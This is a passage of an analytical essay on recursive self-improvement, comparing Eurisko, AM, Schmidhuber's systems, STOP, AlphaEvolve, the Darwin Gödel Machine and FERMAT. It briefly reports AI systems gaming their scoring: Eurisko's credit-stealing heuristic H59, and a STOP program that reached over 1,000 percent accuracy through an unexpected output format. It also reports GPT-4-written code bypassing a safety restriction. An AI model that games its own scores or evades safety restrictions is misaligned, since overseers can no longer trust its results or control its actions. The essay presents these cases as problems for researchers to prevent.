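Waterman's thesis also qualifies Lenat's point about brevity. He thought formulas were hard for a program to learn because they express heuristics so compactly. One of his examples is the formula E + 3, where E runs from 1 to 6. Three rules can approximate it by giving 8 if E is above 4, 6 if E is 3 or 4, and 4 otherwise. The rules are longer and less accurate than the formula, but a program can correct one without affecting the others. If the program changes the plus sign in the formula to a multiplication sign, nearly every answer changes. Short code helps a learning program only when a small edit also makes a small, sensible difference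 to what the code does.

### Changing the machinery itself

Eurisko never managed to improve its main control loop, but making the loop a unit was still useful. It let Eurisko explain what it was doing and flag a possible infinite loop when something ran far longer than usual. Eurisko could also detect when a heuristic's quick first test was slower than the thorough test meant to follow it. This happened many times with heuristics the program had written, and Eurisko was able to correct the problem.

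Lenat blamed the bugs that followed every attempt to change the control loop on Eurisko's "inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". He was partly complaining that Eurisko lacked knowledge, since a skilled programmer can alter a control loop without breaking it. Fragile code makes that lack of knowledge more harmful. Eurisko could learn from a bad ship design by losing a simulated battle, but after a bad change to the loop that ran everything, it might no longer be able to detect the mistake.

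One remedy for fragility is to test changes on a copy while the original keeps running. Another is to break the program into small pieces with known purposes. Lenat had some evidence that this works, because all of Eurisko's successful program edits were to functions described in units. Fragility therefore looks like the easiest of the four causes to reduce by design, although a program that can edit itself safely may still lack a way to find changes worth trying.

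The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber focused on changing the learning method itself. His thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), discussed Eurisko and started from the idea that no small set of learning algorithms is enough, and that a program needs many strategies suited to different circumstances. He proposed evolving programs that improve other programs, then evolving programs that improve those improvers, and so on.

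He took this further in the 1990s with what he called incremental self-improvement. Evolutionary programs usually change things by random mutation, and the method of mutation stays the same. His report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* describes a system that treated changes to itself like any other action, so it could potentially develop a "smart" way of searching and use it in place of the "dumb" one.

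Such a system needs a way to judge its changes, and Schmidhuber used the rate at which it earned reward. At certain times the system checked whether it had earned reward faster since each surviving change than over the longer period since the change before it. If not, it undid the change. Suppose a system earns 100 points in its first 100 hours and then changes itself. It earns 30 points in the next 20 hours, changes itself again, and earns 12 in the next 10. Since the first change it has earned 42 points in 30 hours, or 1.4 an hour, which is more than its average of about 1.1 over all 130 hours. Since the second change it has earned 1.2 an hour, which is less than 1.4, so it undoes the second change and keeps the first.

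H59 would probably not have survived this test, because getting credit for other rules' discoveries doesn't increase the reward from outside the system. The test also counts the time the system spends on learning, so a slow improvement has to bring in enough extra reward to make up for that time. But the test can still misjudge changes. A change may look good because the task happened to get easier, and one that would increase reward only after a thousand hours is likely to be undone before then.

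Schmidhuber claimed that, in principle, such a system could improve its own learning strategy with no important theoretical limit except the size of the hardware. This claim doesn't cover how long the improvement would take. The demonstrations were small, with tasks such as learning to get through mazes, and they gave no sign that improvement kept accelerating. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) summarises his later work, including a 2003 design called the Gödel machine. It would rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. This would deal with the bugs that defeated Eurisko, but the proofs may be extremely hard to find.

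The programs differ a good deal in how much of their own learning they could alter.

| Program | Did it modify its own learning rules? | What it learned or changed | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedberg's machine | no | the instructions in a short program | the method of scoring and replacing instructions |
| Waterman's poker program | no | rules for betting | how it adjusted rules, and the table of how facts mattered |
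| AM | no | mathematical concepts | all the heuristics |
| Eurisko | yes | concepts, slots and heuristics, including some that wrote heuristics | the protected code, and in practice the main control loop |
| Cyrano | Haase designed it to, but reported no resulting speed-up | mathematical concepts | the basic ways of combining concepts |
| Schmidhuber's self-modifying systems | yes | behaviour, and the method of changing it | the reward and the test for undoing changes |

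Waterman's program is the clearest success in the table, and it could not modify its learning rules. This shows that a program can learn heuristics well without being able to improve how it learns them. It doesn't show that self-modification is useless, because poker betting with a trainer was a much easier problem than Eurisko's.

### Faults that design can remove

The insight-driven view holds only if better design could have removed whatever stopped Eurisko. Lenat's redesigns had already dealt with AM's fixed heuristics and Eurisko's early junk, and Haase designed a version of Canonize that should be able to use its own results. This history can be read as a series of ordinary faults, with researchers stopping before they had fixed the last one.

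A less hopeful reading of the same history is that each redesign may have moved a single problem, how to know which changes are worth making, somewhere else. Once AM could make concepts, it needed better heuristics. Once Eurisko could make heuristics, it needed better slots, and once Haase had a reliable supply of concepts, he needed a way to choose among them.

The four causes don't all support the same conclusion. Long definitions look like a mostly fixable problem. Once a program has defined and named primes, its next definition can use the name and stay short, as long as the program picks the right things to name. Careful design can also make code less fragile. A program will need new vocabulary for every new subject, but finding it need not get harder. If the program can find the slots for a new field about as easily as it found those for the last, it will progress steadily but not speed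 up.

The time needed to judge changes is the most likely permanent obstacle, because it can multiply with each level of rules about rules. Even here the case isn't conclusive, since quick preliminary tests can eliminate most bad rules, and a program doesn't need an endless series of levels if a heuristic can work on itself, as R26 did. But a rule that works on rules still has to be judged by the rules it produces, and waiting for those results takes time.

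A program can also keep improving even if it meets the same obstacle at every level. Suppose that each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the one before, and that the first takes a month. If each one makes the program three times as fast at finding the next, the second takes two thirds of a month and the third less than half a month. If each makes it only one and a half times as fast, the second takes a month and a third and the third nearly two months. The insight-driven view requires a design whose speed at finding improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Nobody has measured either quantity for Eurisko.

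The most useful evidence would be a record of how many useful heuristics a self-improving program finds in, say, each hundred hours. Lenat reports 11 mathematical heuristics in 500 hours, an average of one every 45 hours, but he does not say whether they came at a steady rate, at an increasing rate, or nearly all in the first week. Eurisko recorded when it created each unit, so someone could run the recovered program for a long time and plot how the rate changed.

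Experimenters could not rely on the program's own scores to judge which heuristics were useful, because H59 would have ranked near the top. A better test is whether a heuristic helps a fresh copy of the program on a new task. The experimenters would also need a second version that can discover heuristics but can't use them to discover more. If the full version's rate of discovery rises while the restricted version's stays flat, its discoveries are helping it make further discoveries, as recursive self-improvement requires. If both rates fall together, the subject may be running out of easy ideas, and the experimenters should move both versions to a new subject.

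Other changes could show which cause was responsible for a decline. If edits to short definitions succeed as often late in a run as they did early on, and only edits to long ones succeed less often, then the length of the definitions is the cause. If the success rate recovers when a person adds a few well-chosen slots, the program lacked vocabulary. The experimenters could also give each new heuristic ten times as many trials before scoring it. If much better heuristics then survived, poor judgement of heuristics had been holding the program back. But this test would take about ten times as much computer time, so a good result would also support the view that Eurisko mainly needed a faster machine.

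## The view that computation and learned models were missing, tested on later programs

Eurisko ran on an early-1980s workstation and used a small set of rules and scores to judge which changes were promising. These limits may be the main reason it stalled. If so, a similar loop of proposing, testing and keeping changes might have gone much further with far more computation and a model that had learned from large amounts of data which changes are worth trying. Such programs now exist, and their developers have run some of the comparisons that Lenat did not.

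### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

The best-known general argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation have been the most effective "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available.

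Sutton's view fits Eurisko fairly well. Lenat wrote its first heuristics by hand, which was a sensible way to save time on a slow machine. But the Traveller fleets also depended on about 10,000 simulated battles, and simulation is a general method that benefits directly from faster hardware. If Sutton is right, simulation was the part of Eurisko worth developing further, because the hand-written rules were only a stopgap.

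Lenat could have objected that Eurisko was also a general method, since he used it in eight fields. But his papers contain no test of whether more computation would have improved its results. Sutton's lesson is also hard to apply to any one program because people tend to decide in hindsight which methods were general enough to count.

### How much computation Eurisko had

The table below is an order-of-magnitude estimate. It assumes that Lenat's workstation performed about a million simple operations a second and that one core of a modern processor performs ten billion. It also assumes a language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token (a word or part of a word). Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, and an operation on a 1981 workstation is not quite equivalent to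 one in a neural network.

| Task | Operations, roughly | Compared with all of Eurisko's Traveller work |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's 1,300 hours on Traveller | 5 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Running one modern processor core for 100 seconds | 10¹² | one fifth |
| Writing a page of text with the language model | 10¹⁴ | about 20 times |
| Training a leading language model | 10²⁵ or more | at least a trillion times |

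All the computation Eurisko used on Traveller would let the language model generate about 25 tokens, or one sentence. A single modern core could simulate all 10,000 battles in about 8 minutes, as long as Lenat's machine took to simulate one.

A faster computer would have helped Eurisko, but speed alone would probably not have kept it improving for long. If each further level of rules about rules takes 12 times as long to judge, a machine 10,000 times as fast can add fewer than four levels. Similarly, if a program edits definitions blindly and each line has a 95 percent chance of surviving an edit, 10,000 times as many tries make up for about 180 extra lines. The stronger form of the view is therefore that Eurisko needed computation mainly to train something that could propose better changes.

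### Language models that propose changes

Several recent programs use a language model in this way. One of the first to apply it to the program's own code was the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built around an "improver". The improver is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code:

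Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here L is the language model and Iₜ is the improver after t rounds. The score û is the average quality of an improver's solutions to a set of practice tasks. STOP therefore scores an improver by how well it improves other programs, on the assumption that it will also be good at improving itself.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works on a user's program instead of its own. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

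1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier versions, along with some other versions as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model returns edits, each consisting of a piece of the old code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new version, usually on easy tests first.
5. It stores promising versions in the database.

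Novikov and colleagues report that they tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and that it matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a method from 1969. The developers reported these results themselves, but they published the mathematical constructions, which others can check. Davis, in notes hosted by New York University's computer science department, pointed out that nobody outside Google could yet use or study the system.

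AlphaEvolve handles much longer pieces of code than AM, whose edits worked much less well once definitions reached half a page. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved functions of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of suggestions from a language model. AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and typically needs only thousands of suggestions. The models had improved in the meantime, but Google DeepMind had also changed the design to give the model much more context and allow hours for each test. AlphaEvolve gained from larger models when FunSearch had gained nothing, so the benefit of a better model seems to depend on a design that can use it.

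AlphaEvolve can also evolve search methods, which makes it look more like Eurisko. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues gave each evolved method a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. Methods that made large changes did best early in a run, and those that made fine adjustments did best later. AlphaEvolve was in effect writing heuristics, but the new heuristics did not change how it wrote the next ones, so it was less recursive than Eurisko. It still found new mathematics, while Lenat reported none from Eurisko.

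### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further in Eurisko's direction. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces that design's proofs with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and change files. This agent has two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code.

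The system prefers agents that score well and have few working descendants. It gives each agent a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves only 20 percent but has no offspring gets about 0.05, so the system still picks it about half as often. A poor agent can therefore become the ancestor of a good one.

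After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had written code to view files by line, replace short passages, and have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task. A human programmer might well have thought of any of these changes.

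None of the three systems changes its language model during a run.

| System | What it may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | the improver, which asks for and selects new versions | the language model, the practice tasks and the score |
| AlphaEvolve | marked parts of the user's program and, optionally, some of its own instructions to the model | the language model, the scoring function and the main loop |
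| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools, prompts and working methods | the language models, the tests, and the rules for archiving and choosing agents |

In Eurisko's terms, these programs can rewrite some of their heuristics but not the underlying model, which they use for most of the reasoning. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will retrain their own models, but considered that too expensive to try.

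### The same design with a different model

STOP is the clearest test of how much the model matters, because Zelikman and colleagues ran the same design with three different models. The task was to predict whether a hidden selection of bits contained an odd number of ones, given examples with some wrong labels. The average score on new examples rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3 percent.

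The original improver scored 65 percent with GPT-3.5 and 61 percent with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 wrote ambitious solutions that ran out of time. So a lower starting score does not explain GPT-3.5's failure to improve. GPT-3.5 often chose a reasonable method, such as a genetic algorithm, but implemented it badly. It also proposed changes, such as replacing text at random in a small share of lines, that did little harm to a short solution but ruined the longer improver. AM had much the same trouble with long definitions.

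One improver that GPT-4 had written also did better than the original on five tasks not used to develop it, so some of what STOP learned was general. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on a standard logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

This is good evidence that a self-improving design may need a capable enough model before it improves at all. But the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may come from differences in design and data as well as computation.

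The evidence from AlphaEvolve is less one-sided. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better as the underlying model improves. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, it cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A mixture of the two models sometimes did better than the expensive model alone, perhaps because the cheap model's worse suggestions added variety.

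They also varied the amount of parallel computation. Runs with 20 threads beat the best published result much sooner than runs with 2, but used more calls to the model in total. Wagner, who worked on this comparison, also helped develop AlphaEvolve, so the comparison is not an independent check.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks using models that anyone can download. This is some evidence that other groups can get similar results without Google's models. The system's developers also ran two other open systems with matched settings and budgets, and CodeEvolve did better on 6 of 9 problems. If the models and budgets were equal, the difference came from design. But nine problems is a small sample, and developers know how to get the most out of their own system.

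Zhang and colleagues tried changing the model after the Darwin Gödel Machine had finished its search. For SWE-bench, they took the best agent that had evolved with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with two other models. For Polyglot, they took an agent that had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the exercises.

| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | Original agent | Self-modified agent |
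|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures that the improvements carry over between models. This is convincing for SWE-bench, where the newer Claude did no better than the older one until it had the self-modified code. On Polyglot the gains nearly vanish, and the original agent scores higher with either Claude model than the self-modified agent does with o3-mini, so switching models would have raised the score more than all 80 rounds of self-modification did.

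So the agent's design mattered far more than the change of model on one benchmark, and far less on the other. But all of these figures come from swapping the model after the search, so they don't show how well a weaker model would have modified the agent, which only the STOP experiment tested.

A better model also didn't remove Lenat's problem with H59, the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. In one STOP experiment, a program returned its answers in an unexpected format and got an accuracy score of more than 1,000 percent. In another test, GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed a safety restriction in 0.42 percent of attempts, compared with 0.12 percent for GPT-3.5. Like Lenat, the developers of these systems have to prevent programs from tampering with their own scoring.

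### The same model without self-modification

Zhang and colleagues also kept the model fixed and removed parts of the design. In one version, new agents went into the archive as usual, but the original agent made every change, so improvements could not help produce later ones. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. A third always modified the best agent so far.

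| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without self-modification still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model propose changes and keeping a varied archive of the results. Without the archive, almost all of the improvement disappeared, even though the agents could still modify themselves. One bad change could make every later change harder, and the system had no earlier version to return to.

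Self-modification did help, though. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the 80 agents that the full system produced could still edit code. When the original agent made every change, the figure was 32.5 percent, and progress soon tailed off. In the full system, better agents were also better at producing working agents, as recursive self-improvement requires.

But producing a working agent is a low bar, and the version without an archive also managed only 32.5 percent, even though it modified itself. The results are also somewhat noisy, because the Polyglot subset had only about 50 tasks, so a difference of 10 points is about five tasks. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the full system is fairly consistent, but those runs don't show how much the restricted versions vary. Language models have also probably seen SWE-bench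 material in training.

Zhang and colleagues did not show that progress speeds up. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and they do not know whether the system would keep improving in a longer run. They expect the underlying model's abilities to limit the system, and think further progress will need better reasoning and more efficient use of computation. Their position is close to the view that Eurisko lacked computation and a learned model, even though they had good reason to emphasise self-modification.

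### Learning what is interesting

AM's most direct descendant among recent programs is FERMAT, an environment for inventing mathematical concepts. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, 2025) designed it to test whether a program could learn to judge which concepts deserve attention, a judgment Lenat had written into AM by hand.

FERMAT starts with a few concepts, such as zero, the next number, and equality. It has nine rules for making new definitions and four for making conjectures. One rule turns "y is x times z" into "there is some z for which y is x times z", which means x divides y. A separate program tries to prove or refute the conjectures. As with AM, the number of possible next steps soon becomes enormous, so FERMAT uses a measure of interestingness to choose among them.

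Tsoukalas and colleagues took five hand-written measures from HR, a program from 2000 that also formed mathematical concepts, and compared them with measures that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, had written and improved by evolution. They evolved these measures with a version of FunSearch and with their own method, EvoAbstract, which also built a library of useful pieces of code from the best measures for later ones to use. They scored each measure by how many items from a list of known concepts and results it helped FERMAT find in 60 seconds. For number theory, the list had 180 items from a textbook.

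| Measure of interestingness | Starting from zero and the next number | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from a field of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best hand-written measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Five hand-written measures combined | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o, without evolution | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved with FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
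| Evolved with EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The best hand-written measure prefers concepts that take few steps to construct. This was a good rule for AM too, as long as useful definitions stayed short. The learned measures found more than twice as many known items when starting from basic arithmetic, but were only slightly better when starting from the smallest set.

GPT-4o is a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, but its best measure did far worse than those the smaller model evolved. A language model was not enough without repeated tests and a way to build on earlier attempts, both of which Eurisko had. The comparison is not perfectly even, since the evolved measures went through more rounds of writing and testing.

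Some of AM's problems recurred. FERMAT had to discover prime numbers before it could do much of interest with them, but by then it had so many other concepts that it rarely used primes well. EvoAbstract's library helped early on but later seemed to hold it back, because the model kept reusing the same pieces of code. The program also could not invent new rules for making concepts, which Tsoukalas and colleagues leave as an open problem.

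This is fairly good evidence that learned judgement can beat hand-written judgement when both use the same rules for making concepts. It is weaker evidence about AM itself, since nobody put AM's 243 heuristics into FERMAT. FERMAT also had a list of right answers to learn from. A new field has no textbook to supply such a list, so somebody would have to find another way to score its concepts.

### Editing the rules of improvement

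Other recent work tries to let programs edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. This is closer to Lenat's original plan for Eurisko. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two such systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, and credits systems of this kind with gains in more than one field. Showing that editing the procedure caused a gain would require a comparison with a version that has the same model and a fixed procedure.

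Researchers have also studied how to judge an agent that will produce other agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will be good at improving itself. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine instead measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). That is a more direct measure of what recursive self-improvement needs, but descendants take time to produce and test, a difficulty Eurisko also had with rules about rules.

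People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues reported only a few hours of preparation for a typical problem. The difference may be that many of their mathematical problems had a clear quantity to maximise, just as a Traveller battle had a winner and a loser. In fields without such a clear measure of success, deciding how to score solutions may be a large part of the research.

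AlphaEvolve has also contributed to the development of AI, according to Google DeepMind, the company that built it. Its developers write that it sped up the training of the language model it runs on. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, and that engineers built one of its circuit changes into a forthcoming AI chip. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) said that AlphaEvolve was being used in critical parts of the company's infrastructure.

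A saving of 0.7 percent is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but if finding such a rule takes a month of computation, the saving brings the next one forward by only about five hours. The process could sustain itself only if later gains were much larger or much more frequent. Eurisko's edits to its own Lisp code had the same weakness, since making a program slightly faster does not make it much better at finding improvements.

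### Whether the learned models were insights too

Someone who holds the insight-driven view can accept nearly all of this and still claim to have been right. The transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's language models, was a design idea. So was using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, by rewarding lines of reasoning that reach correct answers. Without ideas like these, the additional computation would have gone into methods that used it much less effectively. Someone also has to think of the general methods that Sutton says work best.

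This is a good reply, but it changes what the view predicts. The original prediction was that a few people with a clever design would get very far without vast amounts of computation. If Lenat had thought of the transformer in 1981 and used all 1,300 hours of his Traveller time to train one, he could have trained a network of about 200,000 parameters on 4 million tokens of text, the equivalent of a few dozen novels. This estimate uses a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Such a network might have learned to spell, but it would not have proposed useful changes to Eurisko.

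The transformer is also a doubtful example of a single big insight. Zhang and colleagues point out that it built on years of earlier work, including recurrent neural networks and attention, a way for a network to weigh different parts of its input. Each side will be tempted to call it either one large insight or the latest of many small ones, depending on which suits its case. If every successful method counts as an insight, the claim that AI needs insights can't be proved wrong. Neither can Sutton's lesson if every method that benefits from computation counts in its favour.

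A fairer test would vary design and computation separately. Researchers could train older and newer network designs on the same data with the same amount of computation, then repeat this with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computation. If the older designs keep catching up as computation grows, computation was the main thing missing. If one new design does at small scale what older ones cannot do even with a thousand times the computation, that favours the insight-driven view. If performance improves through dozens of small changes, the result fits neither view well.

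Researchers could now run a similar test on Eurisko, since its code is available. One version would run unchanged on a modern computer for as long as it kept finding anything useful. In a second, a language model would propose the changes. A third would use the same model and the same number of tests, but replace Lenat's heuristics and agenda with a plain evolutionary loop. If the unchanged version soon stalled and the other two did equally well, Eurisko had mainly lacked a learned model. If the second version clearly beat the third, Lenat's design would still be adding something the model had not learned from its data.
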